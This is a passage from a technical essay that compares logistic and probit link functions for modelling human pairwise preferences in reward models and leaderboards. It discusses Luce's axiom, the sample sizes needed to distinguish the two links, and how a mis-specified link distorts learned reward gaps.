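If the three choices are independent, each side is the probability of a circle of preferences, so under the rule the two directions are equally likely. The probit link violates the rule slightly. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the probit gives one direction a probability of 6.7% and the other 7.2%. But the product rule holds if and only if log odds add up along a chain of options, which is already the logistic model. The rule therefore restates the logistic link in terms of observable frequencies and gives no separate reason to believe it.

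One can argue for the logistic link by accepting the choice axiom for menus of more than two options and assuming that pairs obey the same law. The strength of this argument depends on whether the axiom is plausible with three options.

### Adding a near-duplicate

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, using the example of a listener who chooses between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and is then also offered the same symphony under a different conductor. Later writers used buses instead. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets a third and driving falls from 50% to 33%. A real commuter who doesn't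 care about colour would presumably still drive half the time and split the rest between the buses.

The axiom fails here because the two buses share nearly all their good and bad points. Whatever puts the commuter off the red bus on a rainy morning also puts them off the blue one. The logistic formula treats the commuter's impressions of the two buses as independent, so it overstates the probability that they will choose a bus over the car.

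Thurstone's Case V fails in the same way. If three options have equal scores and independent, identically distributed errors, each has a one-third chance of being chosen by symmetry, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The duplicate is therefore an objection to the independence assumption and gives no reason to prefer the probit link. Thurstone's general law can handle duplicates because it allows correlated errors. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another remedy, a model by Bobu and colleagues in which a person first chooses a feature and then chooses among the options that have it. Bobu and colleagues found that this model captured human feedback better than the standard Boltzmann model.

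None of this is visible in a single pair. Every pairing of the car, the red bus and the blue bus is an even split, so three equal scores fit perfectly. More generally, one pair yields one probability, and any probability strictly between zero and one can be matched by some score gap.

Similarity can show across several pairs, though. Suppose A and A′ are the same story, except that A′ contains a typo, and B is a poem. Annotators who compare the two stories notice the typo and pick A 95% of the time. Against the poem the typo hardly matters, so A wins 51% of the time and A′ wins 49%. Under either the logistic or the probit link, the two comparisons with the poem imply that A should beat A′ only 52% of the time. To fit all three figures, a link would have to rise from 51% to 95% when the gap in value doubles, so every preference of intermediate strength would have to come from a gap between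 those two sizes. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies models that can represent such choices. In these models the probability depends on the difference in value divided by a distance between the options, so a small difference counts for more when the options are alike.

Developers often draw both responses in a pair from the same language model, so near-duplicates are probably common in preference data. But the red bus problem arises only in models of a choice among three or more options, as in learning from demonstrations or whole rankings.

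### Maximum entropy

Jeon and colleagues offer a justification that does not use Luce's axiom. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They model this by assuming that the average reward of a person's choices is some amount ε below the best available reward. Many probability distributions have that average. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), because it is the most spread out and so adds the least information beyond the known average.

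To find it, attach a multiplier β to the condition on the average reward and another, λ, to the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(c) to zero gives

−log P(c) − 1 + β r(c) + λ = 0,

so P(c) is proportional to exp(β r(c)). The rationality coefficient is the multiplier on the average-reward condition, and Jeon and colleagues show that it falls as ε rises. A person who never falls short has an infinite β. One whose average is no better than random choice has β = 0.

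With only two options, this maximum-entropy argument gives no reason to prefer the logistic formula. If the better option has a reward advantage of g, the average reward falls short of the best by g times the probability of picking the worse one. Fixing the shortfall at ε therefore fixes that probability at ε/g, so only one distribution meets the condition. A probit annotator also maximises entropy in this sense, with a suitable ε for each pair.

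The logistic curve requires β to be the same for every pair, which means the shortfall ε must vary with the gap. With β = 1, the shortfall is about 0.09 at a gap of 0.2, 0.28 at a gap of 1.2 and 0.07 at a gap of 4. It is small at small gaps because a wrong choice loses little reward, and small at large gaps because wrong choices are rare. If ε were constant instead, the annotator would, implausibly, pick the worse response more often than not whenever the gap was below 2ε.

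One way to justify a constant β is to maximise the total entropy of a whole collection of pairs, subject to a single condition on their average reward. All the pairs then share one multiplier, and each follows σ(βg) exactly. This argument favours the logistic link over the probit for a modeller who knows only the overall average, but it gives no reason to expect that real annotators spread their errors across pairs in the most random way.

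### Choice under a cost of deliberation

Thinking takes effort, and a person may sensibly stop before finding the best option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this among the justifications of Boltzmann rationality, citing a model by Ortega and Braun inspired by thermodynamics. In its simplest form, the person starts with a default distribution over the options, such as an even one, and shifts towards better options at a cost. They maximise

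average reward − (1/β) × KL(choice distribution, default distribution).

This is the objective for training a language model with a KL penalty, with 1/β in place of τ. It has the same solution, which multiplies each option's default probability by exp(β r(c)). When the default is uniform, this is the Boltzmann formula. A high β means deliberation takes little effort.

Measuring the annotator's effort by the KL divergence is an assumption, and for pairs it determines the link. Let p be the probability of picking the better response, g its advantage in reward, and C(p) the effort needed to achieve p. The annotator maximises p·g − C(p), and so raises p until the slope of C equals g. If the slope is log(p/(1 − p)), as it is under the KL divergence with β = 1, the link is logistic. If the slope is Φ⁻¹(p), the link is probit. The two measures of effort are hard to distinguish. Multiplying the probit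 slope by 1.702 brings the two link functions close together, and raising p from 1/2 to 1 then takes an effort of 0.69 in the logistic case and 0.68 in the probit case. The assumption that thinking takes effort therefore favours the logistic link only if there is a reason to measure that effort by the KL divergence.

Models of how people deliberate can give a better reason. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm mention two theories that produce logistic choice: rational inattention, in which processing information takes effort, and the drift-diffusion model. In the basic drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates in small Gaussian steps and drifts towards the better option at a speed proportional to the reward gap. The person answers when the evidence reaches either option's threshold. The probability of reaching the better option's threshold first is a logistic function of the gap. If the person instead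 had to answer after a fixed time, the total evidence would be Gaussian and the link would be probit.

Of these arguments, this one comes closest to favouring the logistic link on psychological grounds. It applies much better to annotators who keep reading until they feel sure enough than to annotators working under a time limit. It also requires the threshold to stay constant across pairs.

### The same formula without mistakes

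All the justifications above explain why one person might choose differently on different occasions. But a pooled dataset can follow the Boltzmann formula even if no individual annotator does. Suppose each annotator has fixed tastes and always picks the response they like better. If tastes vary across annotators in the way that Gumbel errors vary across impressions, the share who prefer y1 is again σ(β(r1 − r2)).

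In this case β measures how much the annotators agree. When 77% choose one response, the other 23% choose the alternative because they like it more, not because they misjudged which is better. A developer who reads β as rationality would dismiss those annotators' preferences as noise.

Asking the same annotators again would distinguish the two cases. Annotators with fixed tastes would repeat their answers. If each annotator chose at random, with a 77% chance of picking the first response, about 35% would change their answer the second time. An ordinary preference dataset has only one label per pair, so it does not contain this information.

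### What happens when biased choices meet a Boltzmann model

People also make systematic errors, such as giving too much weight to the near future or expecting good outcomes too often. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much harm it does to treat such errors as Boltzmann noise. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, and without it they couldn't check what an algorithm inferred.

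Their main test used 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with one bias moved through the environment for up to 30 steps. An algorithm then inferred which of the 64 rewards the person had by applying Bayes' rule exactly. One version used the correct model of the bias, and another assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10.

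Assuming Boltzmann rationality could give a worse answer than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial beliefs. Chan and colleagues illustrate the cause with a short-sighted person in a grid who walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. Someone using the Boltzmann model, which can't represent that horizon, would attribute the choice to the rewards and infer that the nearby one can't be much smaller than the other.

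In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann one. Correctly modelled biases could even be more informative than perfect rationality. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all of them, so the algorithm learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, and the algorithm gained about half the information it needed.

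These numbers don't transfer directly to chatbots, because the simulated people planned sequences of actions, whereas an annotator compares two finished texts. Fixing β at 10 may also have made the Boltzmann model look worse than it would have with a different value.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, fitted β instead. They showed each person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and used this feedback to estimate β before trying to learn an unknown reward. In simulations, fitting β led to lower regret than the default of β = 1 when people were short-sighted or attended only to the most intense moments of an experience, but not when they were over-optimistic. Even where fitting β helped, it often did much worse than an algorithm with the true model of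 the bias.

They also found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the algorithm assigns high probability to the wrong reward. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains a best fit at any β, even one that is too low.

Seven real people then gave both demonstrations and comparisons in a similar grid world, where the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. This is weak evidence about people who judge long chatbot answers, since the experiment had only seven users and an easy task.

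Fitting one β for a whole dataset would do little for an ordinary reward model, because a neural network can make up for a wrong β by producing larger or smaller scores. Ghosal and colleagues searched a fixed grid of 1,000 reward functions, so their rewards could not rescale freely in this way. A fitted β matters more when the same reward is learned from different kinds of feedback, because it then determines how much weight each kind gets.

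### Varying β from one comparison to the next

A network cannot cancel β by rescaling its scores if β differs between comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use this to reduce the influence of biased labels. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

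β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where the threshold θ and the steepness k are tuned on validation data. A label that looks biased gets a β near zero and one that looks sound gets a β near one.

Horter and colleagues' larger test used a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring. Each question had one correct and one biased response. They simulated annotators by marking the biased response as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a language model against it. With varying β, the language model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or chosen at random, it answered correctly about 1.7% of the time.

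The formula predicts that every fixed β will fail. If three out of four labels favour the biased response, the best fit gives that response the higher score at any positive β. When β varies and a pair's scores are equal, each label shifts the scores in proportion to its own β. One correct label can therefore outweigh three biased ones if its β is more than three times as large as theirs. When the researchers increased the ratio to five biased labels for each correct one, accuracy fell to 53.5%.

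Rationality is a questionable name for this coefficient. An annotator who picks the wrong answer three times in four is not a noisy judge of correctness, since noise alone would never push the error rate above one half. The improvement comes from the language model's ability to identify biased answers. Relative to training with a fixed β, the language model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four kinds where the judge was close to guessing. Since the labels were simulated, the experiment does not show how well the method would work with the less regular errors of real annotators.

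### A wrong curve or a wrong quantity

The biased people in these studies reveal a distinction that the word "noise" tends to hide. Write an annotator's choices as

P(y1 preferred to y2) = F(q(y1) − q(y2)),

where q is whatever the annotator is actually comparing. A reward model can be wrong about the curve F, or it can be wrong in assuming that q is the reward the developer wants to learn.

Ghosal and colleagues isolate the second error in simulations. Their biased people followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, with β = 1, but applied it to distorted values. A short-sighted person, for example, discounted the future too heavily. Inference still went wrong, even though the noise had exactly the form the algorithm assumed.

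When people compare clips of a robot, the usual assumption is that they compare the total reward collected in each clip. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Knox and colleagues that keeps the Boltzmann formula but replaces total reward with regret, a measure of how far the robot's actions fell short of the best possible ones. A robot that starts far from its goal and heads straight for it may collect less reward than one that starts close and wanders, yet have less regret. Knox and colleagues proved that using regret makes the reward identifiable, which it generally is not under the usual assumption, and found that the resulting behaviour matched human preferences better. However, computing regret requires knowing the best possible behaviour.

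Annotators comparing chatbot answers may reward a confident tone when the developer wants accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study by Hosking and colleagues in which people tended to favour assertiveness over factuality, because facts are hard to check without help. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. The false answer then scores 0.85 higher under the logistic link and 0.52 higher under the probit link. It also scores higher under any other increasing link F with F(0) = 1/2, because F exceeds 1/2 only when the score gap is positive.

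## Whether choice data can tell one link from another

Suppose a researcher knew the true score gap in every comparison and only had to find out whether annotators follow the logistic or the probit link. The researcher could compare how probable the recorded choices are under each link. For each choice, they would take the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two links and add it to a running total. On average, the total moves towards the true link. A lead of 3 means that the data are about 20 times as probable under one link as under the other, which most people would accept as fairly good evidence.

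With the factor of 1.702 matching the scales, the better response wins 84.1% of the time under the probit link at a gap of 1, and 84.6% under the logistic. Each comparison then adds an average of about 0.000075 units to the total in favour of the true link, so a lead of 3 takes about 40,000 comparisons. The table gives the same calculation for larger gaps.

| Score gap (probit units) | Comparisons needed if the logistic is true | Comparisons needed if the probit is true |
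|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 1,700 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 700 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1,100 | 3,100 |

Larger reward gaps make the logistic and probit links easier to tell apart because the two curves differ more in their tails than in their middles. Beyond a gap of 3, the test gets harder again because upsets, in which the lower-reward option is chosen, are very rare under either link.

Few real datasets consist entirely of pairs with a gap of 3. The agreement rate among OpenAI's labellers suggested a typical gap of about 1. If one pair in ten had a gap of 3 and the rest had a gap of 1, reaching a lead of 3 would take about 6,000 comparisons, and the pairs with a gap of 3 would provide 87% of the evidence.

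That evidence is also fragile because it depends on a few surprising choices. In 700 comparisons at a gap of 3, the logistic link predicts about four upsets and the probit link about one. Upsets are also the choices most likely to be slips. An annotator who follows the probit link but presses the wrong button once in 200 comparisons would pick the worse response 0.63% of the time at this gap, close to the 0.60% that the logistic link predicts. A test that doesn't account for slips would count them as evidence for the logistic link.

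Statisticians have studied the same problem in ordinary regression, where the choice is between logit and probit models of a yes-or-no outcome. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, reviews two studies of it. Chambers and Cox (1967) looked for the most powerful test of the logistic against the probit, and of the probit against the logistic. Their simulations showed that such tests need fairly large samples. Chen and Tsurumi (2010) tried five criteria for picking the better model and found that at least 1,000 observations were necessary. None of the five worked well when the outcomes split about evenly between yes and no, and only two did when the split was uneven. One was the Akaike information criterion, which reduces to comparing the two likelihoods when both models have the same number of parameters.

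A threshold of 1,000 fits the calculation for gaps of 2 or 3 but is far too low for gaps near 1. In pairwise data, the warning about even splits applies to how evenly choices split within individual pairs. The overall split means little because anyone can change it by listing the responses in a different order.

### When the gaps have to be estimated

The true gaps are unknown, and much of the data goes into estimating them. A single pair cannot test a link, because any link can match one observed percentage with a suitable gap. A test becomes possible only when the same responses appear in several comparisons. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, those results fix the two gaps under each link. The gap between A and C must be their sum, so each link predicts the result of the third comparison. Yellott showed that two links are indistinguishable from pairwise choices if and only if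 they always predict the same third result.

The next table shows the predictions for two such chains. In one, A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1. In the other, A beats B and B beats C, each 95% of the time. The Laplace link follows from Dawkins's threshold model. The linear link rises in a straight line and stops at 0 and 1. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the linear and logistic links are the two most common in work on learning from human feedback, and links other than the logistic are popular mainly in theoretical papers.

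| Link | A beats C after odds of 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 | C beats A after 95% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 91.7% | never |
| Probit | 86.5% | 0.05% |
| Logistic | 85.7% | 0.28% |
| Laplace | 83.3% | 0.50% |
| Cauchit | 82.0% | 2.5% |

Some of these links are easy to tell apart. If the logistic link is true and the odds for the first two pairs are known exactly, about 150 judgments of A against C give the logistic a lead of 3 over the linear link in the milder chain. The same lead takes about 1,400 judgments over the Laplace link and about 10,000 over the probit. If the researcher has to estimate all three percentages, separating the logistic from the probit takes about 25,000 judgments of each pair.

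Every smooth link is approximately linear when the reward gap is small enough, so choices between nearly equal responses provide almost no evidence about which link is right. A linear link would fit those choices just as well as a logistic or probit one. This weakens a common defence of the logistic and probit models, stated in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), that they are often the most accurate when the options are close in value.

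Graded answers would make a better test. In the cumulative models that Cattelan describes, an annotator answers on a scale, for example from "strongly prefer A" through "no preference" to "strongly prefer B". The answer depends on where the annotator's noisy impression of the gap falls among a set of thresholds. Five possible answers yield four independent percentages per pair, which the model fits with one gap for that pair and two threshold values shared by all pairs. Ten pairs give 40 percentages for 12 unknowns, so even pairs with no response in common can reveal the shape of the link if enough people judge each pair.

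Psychologists have used extra response categories in this way to separate other pairs of models. Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, asked two undergraduates to sort eight sounds into eight categories of loudness, because the predictions of the two models in the title differ only when there are at least three categories. Developers who collect the strength of a preference and then discard it lose the labels that could best test their link. However, some people use only part of a scale, which distorts the thresholds.

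### Same order, same scores, same probabilities

When researchers report that the two links "agree", they can mean that both rank the items in the same order, give the same scores once the units match, or predict the same choice probabilities. Cattelan's data on the Viennese students can be used to check all three. The 303 students compared six universities in 15 pairs, making 4,454 choices, with each "no preference" counted as half a choice for each university in the pair. Cattelan published the probit scores. The logistic scores below come from a maximum likelihood fit to the same counts.

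| University | Probit score | Logistic score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.982 | 1.597 | 1.63 |
| Paris | 0.561 | 0.906 | 1.62 |
| Barcelona | 0.333 | 0.538 | 1.62 |
| St. Gallen | 0.325 | 0.525 | 1.62 |
| Milan | 0.240 | 0.388 | 1.62 |
| Stockholm | 0 | 0 | – |

The probit and logistic fits give the same order and nearly proportional scores. Their predicted probabilities differ most for London against Stockholm, the most lopsided pair, where the probit gives London 83.7% and the logistic 83.2%. The students chose London 85.6% of the time. The predictions differ by 0.3 percentage points for London against Paris and by less than 0.1 points for every other pair.

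Both links also fit well. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the predictions are from the observed counts, is 5.5 for the probit and 6.2 for the logistic. Chance alone would produce about 10 if all the choices were independent, which they aren't quite, because each student judged many pairs. The probit leads by 0.37 units of log-likelihood, so the data are about one and a half times as probable under it, which is too small a difference to count as real evidence for the probit. If the probit link were exactly right for these universities, a lead of 3 units would take about 320,000 comparisons, or more than 20,000 students.

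Even then, accuracy would not distinguish the links. Both pick the same favourite in all 15 pairs, and in both cases the favourite wins 64.2% of the choices. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so two models that order every pair the same way have the same accuracy, however different their probabilities are. The likelihoods do differ, but here by less than 0.0001 units per choice.

Mixing up the two links' scales causes a much larger error than choosing the wrong link. London's logistic score is 1.60 above Stockholm's. Someone who put that gap into the probit formula without rescaling it would predict that 94.5% of students prefer London, which is wrong by about nine percentage points. The two links' predictions differ by only half a point when each is fitted properly. Skipping the rescaling would not change the order of the universities.

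The same confusion can arise in simulations. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) compares an ordinary logistic fit with a method that does not assume a particular distribution for the noise. With standard logistic noise, the ordinary fit was usually less biased. With normal noise, it misestimated one of the scores by more than 0.16, while the more flexible method was almost unbiased. But the ordinary fit was just as far off when the noise was logistic with a different spread, where the curve had the right shape and only the unit was wrong. The bias under normal noise therefore probably also comes mostly from the unit rather than the shape of the link, and it would matter much less to someone who needed only the ranking or the ratios between scores.

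### Sensory tests, peer grading and chess

The university data agree with what statisticians generally say about the two models. Hamilton and colleagues write that the fitted models are usually very similar, citing Chambers and Cox and Stern's later article, *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992). Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, go further, describing the estimates and predicted probabilities as nearly identical in practice. They built their software around the Bradley-Terry model partly for that reason, and partly because it is easier to compute and has so many extensions.

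Luce's 1959 book included a table showing that his model and Thurstone's Case V give virtually identical predictions for pairs. Ten years later Dawkins published a large set of pairwise choices in support of his threshold model, which corresponds to the Laplace link. Yellott points out that the logistic and probit links also fit those data very well, so the data are not evidence for thresholds over the alternatives. That all three links fit shows how little ordinary choice data constrain the curve, since the Laplace link has heavier tails than the probit and a sharp corner in the density behind it.

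*Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (Andrich, 1978) discusses a study in which Wainer, Fairbank and Hough scaled the same questionnaire items twice, once from paired comparisons and once from people's direct answers to each item. After an adjustment for the zero point and the unit, the two sets of scale values were equivalent. Both sets came from logistic models, though, so the match doesn't show that the probit link would have given the same values.

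Even when the two links agree, both may be wrong. In *analysis of paired comparison data*, a post to a mailing list on hearing research, Devallez (2009) describes a listening test in which people judged which of two sounds was farther away. The two models gave similar results, and a chi-square test rejected both. This suggests that something the models share is wrong, such as the assumption that each sound has a single position on a single scale.

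*Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014) compared the Bradley-Terry model, Thurstone's model and several others against an outside standard, the staff's final grades. The data came from a university class of about 170 students, who wrote 996 reviews of 42 project posters and 586 reviews of 44 final reports. The students gave marks out of ten, but the ordinal methods used only the order of each student's marks. Random ordering would disagree with the staff on half of the project pairs, and most methods disagreed on between 20% and 30%.

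On the posters, no method did significantly worse than another. On the reports, the best methods were based on the Mallows model, which works with distances between whole rankings and uses no link for pairs. The margins of error were large throughout, and the standard was noisy. Teaching assistants who graded independently disagreed on the order of 34% of report pairs and 47.5% of poster pairs, and the poster figure is hardly better than chance. Such a standard could not reveal a difference of half a percentage point between two links.

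The study was also not designed to isolate the effect of the link. Raman and Joachims gave the scores in both models the same prior, a normal distribution with a variance of 9, which pulls large scores towards zero. Logistic scores are naturally about 1.6 times larger than probit scores, so it pulls harder on them. With more than ten reviews per project the effect was probably small, but a careful comparison would give the logistic model a proportionally wider prior. They compared only the rankings, so their results do not show whether the two models predict equally good probabilities.

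Chess is more promising because players of very different strength meet often and there are millions of games. Arpad Elo's original rating system assumed that a player's performance follows a normal distribution. Many rating systems have since switched to a logistic curve. Sun and colleagues attribute this preference to a better fit to the data and to convenience, citing Elo and the statistician Mark Glickman, but give no figures for the fit.

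The logistic and normal curves give different predictions at rating gaps that are common in chess. When one player is rated 400 points higher, the usual logistic formula gives that player an expected score of 90.9%, counting a draw as half a win. Elo's normal curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points for each player, gives 92.1%. If the ratings were exactly right and no games were drawn, it would take about 3,000 games at this gap for the correct curve to gain a log-likelihood lead of 3 (using natural logs). At 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1.0% under the logistic curve and 0.2% under the normal one.

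But ratings are never exactly right, and their errors flatten the curve. Suppose performances really are normal, and when the rated gap is 400 points, the true gap is equally likely to be 200 or 600. The stronger player's average score is then 87%, below what either formula predicts for 400 points. Weaker players would seem to win too often, and a curve with heavier tails would fit better even though the normal curve was correct for each game. The flatter curve is still the better choice for predicting results from published ratings, but the logistic's success in chess is much less persuasive as evidence about how performances vary.

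### Votes on chatbots

Rankings of chatbots use far more comparisons than any of these studies. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, bases its published score on a rescaled Bradley-Terry fit. The arena first used Elo ratings, updating them after each vote instead of fitting all the votes together. The switch did not test the link, because Elo ratings of chatbots also use the logistic curve.

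Fang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as the baseline for ranking language models, and newer arenas have kept it. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents for data analysis, adds terms for other influences on the vote, such as the position of each answer. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) models ties as well as wins and losses, and comes with leaderbot, an open-source program that fits such models by maximum likelihood. Anyone with the votes could use tools like these to fit several links and compare their likelihoods.

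The 1.7 million votes in the large arena described earlier should be enough to tell the links apart, since 320,000 comparisons would be enough for the universities, where no score gap is larger than 1. The result would be harder to interpret, because the votes pool many users and many kinds of question. If one model wins 95% of the time on programming questions and 55% on casual conversation, and the two are equally common, its pooled win rate is 75%, and the score gap that matches this rate fits neither kind of vote. Pooling flattens the curve much as rating errors do in chess, so a better fit for the logistic might only mean that the questions were varied.

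How models are paired can also distort the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* lists, among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, unbiased sampling of pairings and a network of comparisons that connects every model to every other. The probit model needs both too. If an arena pairs certain models mainly on questions that suit them, the fitted gaps will be wrong under either link, and the link that happens to fit the distorted data more closely will appear better.

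Whether choice data can distinguish the links matters little for a leaderboard's ranking. Changing the link is most likely to reorder two models when their scores are nearly tied, and in those cases the margin of error usually makes the order uncertain anyway. The link matters more for estimating how often the top model would lose to a much weaker one.

### Reward models

Few studies appear to have tested the logistic link directly against the probit in reward models of text. Several proposals relax the logistic assumption, but they usually change other things too. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) replaces a response's single score with a probability distribution over scores, whose shape a neural network learns. The paper shows how this generalises both the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*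 (2026) also treats a response's quality as a distribution, and derives the Bradley-Terry model as the special case in which the difference between two qualities follows a standard logistic distribution.

A model that gives each response its own distribution may predict choices better because the spread can differ between responses, not because of its link. Thurstone's general law allows these differences, but Case V and the Bradley-Terry model do not. Comparing the general law with Bradley-Terry would therefore mix the effect of the normal curve with the effect of the extra spreads. A fair test of the link would let the spread vary in both models or in neither.

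Preference data makes the test harder still because each response typically appears in one comparison, so there is seldom a chain from A to B to C on which the links must make different predictions. Only the features that responses share connect the pairs, so a researcher's chance of telling the links apart depends on how flexible the network is. A network flexible enough to set the reward gap of every pair separately could match any choice percentages under either link.

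OpenAI's rankings of four to nine responses contain chains, but a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has automatically ranked A above C. The third comparison isn't an independent judgment, so it can't serve as a test. A test would need separate judgments of all three pairs, preferably by different people.

A cleaner experiment would keep the network's features fixed and train only the final layer, once with each link. Both losses would then be convex, so randomness in training could not explain a difference in results. The experiment would also have to adjust any penalty on large weights, because the logistic link needs weights about 1.6 times larger to express the same preferences. An equal penalty would constrain the logistic model more, as the shared prior did in the peer-grading study.

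Developers usually report held-out accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Accuracy would probably be the same for both links, or differ by no more than chance. On 3,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The likelihood of the held-out choices is a more sensitive measure, but it still cannot reliably distinguish the links on a small test set. If most gaps are near 1, the true link leads by less than one unit of total log-likelihood on average, even with 10,000 held-out pairs. Equal accuracy would support using either link for best-of-N sampling, but it would not show whether the gaps are the right size for reinforcement learning.

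Researchers can also estimate the curve instead of choosing between two candidates. Fang and colleagues mention work by Song and colleagues (2026) on a pairwise model that leaves the link unspecified. With only a trained reward model, researchers can make a rougher estimate by grouping held-out pairs by their predicted score gap and checking how often annotators chose the higher-scored response in each group. If annotators followed the probit link and the scores were accurate, they would choose the lower-scored response less often in the groups with the largest gaps than the logistic formula predicts. But errors in the reward model's scores make those choices more common in the same groups. A curve that looks logistic could therefore come from annotators who follow the probit link and an imperfect reward model.

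## What a wrong link does to the learned reward

Developers can seldom tell from ordinary preference data which link annotators follow, so they can train with the wrong one without knowing it. Suppose responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators follow the probit link. They choose A over B 84.1% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 97.7% of the time. Now suppose a developer has enough data to know these percentages exactly and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them.

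Under the logistic link, 84.1% corresponds to a score gap of 1.67 and 97.7% to a gap of 3.76. Gaps must add up, so if A is 1.67 above B and B is 1.67 above C, then A is 3.34 above C, which is less than the 3.76 needed for 97.7%. No three scores can therefore match all three percentages. When all pairs are equally frequent, the best fit has gaps of 1.73, 1.73 and 3.46. The model then predicts 84.9% for the two closer pairs and 96.9% for A over C. It ranks all three correctly, and each prediction is within one percentage point of the true value.

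The gaps also keep their true proportions here, but only because the example is symmetrical. If the developer never compares B with C, the fit can match the other two percentages exactly by placing A 1.67 above B and 3.76 above C. B is then 2.09 above C, so the learned gap between B and C is a quarter larger than the one between A and B, although the true gaps are equal.

The wrong link would not affect best-of-N sampling, because the order is still A, B, C, but it would affect reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With τ = 1, a gap of 3.76 multiplies the odds of A over C by 43, whereas twice the gap between A and B would multiply them by 28. Changing τ can compensate for a wrong scale, but not for wrong proportions between the gaps.

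Some wrong links distort the reward gaps far more. Suppose annotators follow the logistic link but answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. A developer who ignores the random answers and fits each pair separately will estimate true gaps of 2, 4 and 8 as 1.68, 2.65 and 2.94. No estimate can exceed 2.94, so a very large improvement raises the learned reward only slightly more than a clear one does.

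### When the order is safe

If every response has its own score, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y preferred to z),

where both sums run over the opponents z that y meets. Suppose every response meets every other equally often. Counting a response as its own opponent adds one half to each side, and the left side then becomes the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo.

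Even if annotators follow a different increasing link from the logistic one in the fitted model, a response with a higher true score is more likely to beat any given opponent, so it wins more often and the fit ranks it higher. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem also allows some responses to appear more often than others, provided both members of each pair are independent draws from the same distribution.

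The probit loss also preserves the order when all pairs are equally frequent. If a probit fit gave the better of two responses the lower score, swapping their scores would reduce the loss, because the better response does at least as well against every opponent.

Uneven pairing can break this guarantee, though it takes at least four responses. Let the true scores be 2.1 for A, 2 for B, 1.05 for C and 0 for D, with annotators who follow the probit link. The data contain only three kinds of comparison:

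| Comparison | First response wins | Gap under the logistic link |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 85.3% | 1.76 |
| C against D | 85.3% | 1.76 |
| B against D | 97.7% | 3.76 |

These comparisons form a chain with no loop, so the logistic model fits all of them perfectly. It places A 3.52 above D and B 3.76 above D, which ranks B above A, but annotators who compared the two directly would choose A 54% of the time. The ranking is wrong because the logistic link stretches one large gap more than two small gaps that add up to the same amount.

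If the link is right, the fitted scores can still converge to the true ones when pairing is uneven. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove this for a wide range of fixed comparison patterns. Their error bound for two items depends partly on the effective resistance between them, a quantity from electrical networks. If each comparison is treated as a wire, two items with many short routes between them have low resistance, and the data determine their score gap more precisely.

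In reward modelling, each response is usually compared with only one other, so we can learn little about a single response from its win count. Any protection against a wrong link has to come from the features that responses share.

### Scores computed from shared features

When the features are fixed, a reward model's score gap is a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features. Li and Duan (1989) proved in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* that when an outcome depends on one such weighted sum, a regression fitted with the wrong link still recovers the true weights up to a common multiplier, provided three conditions hold.

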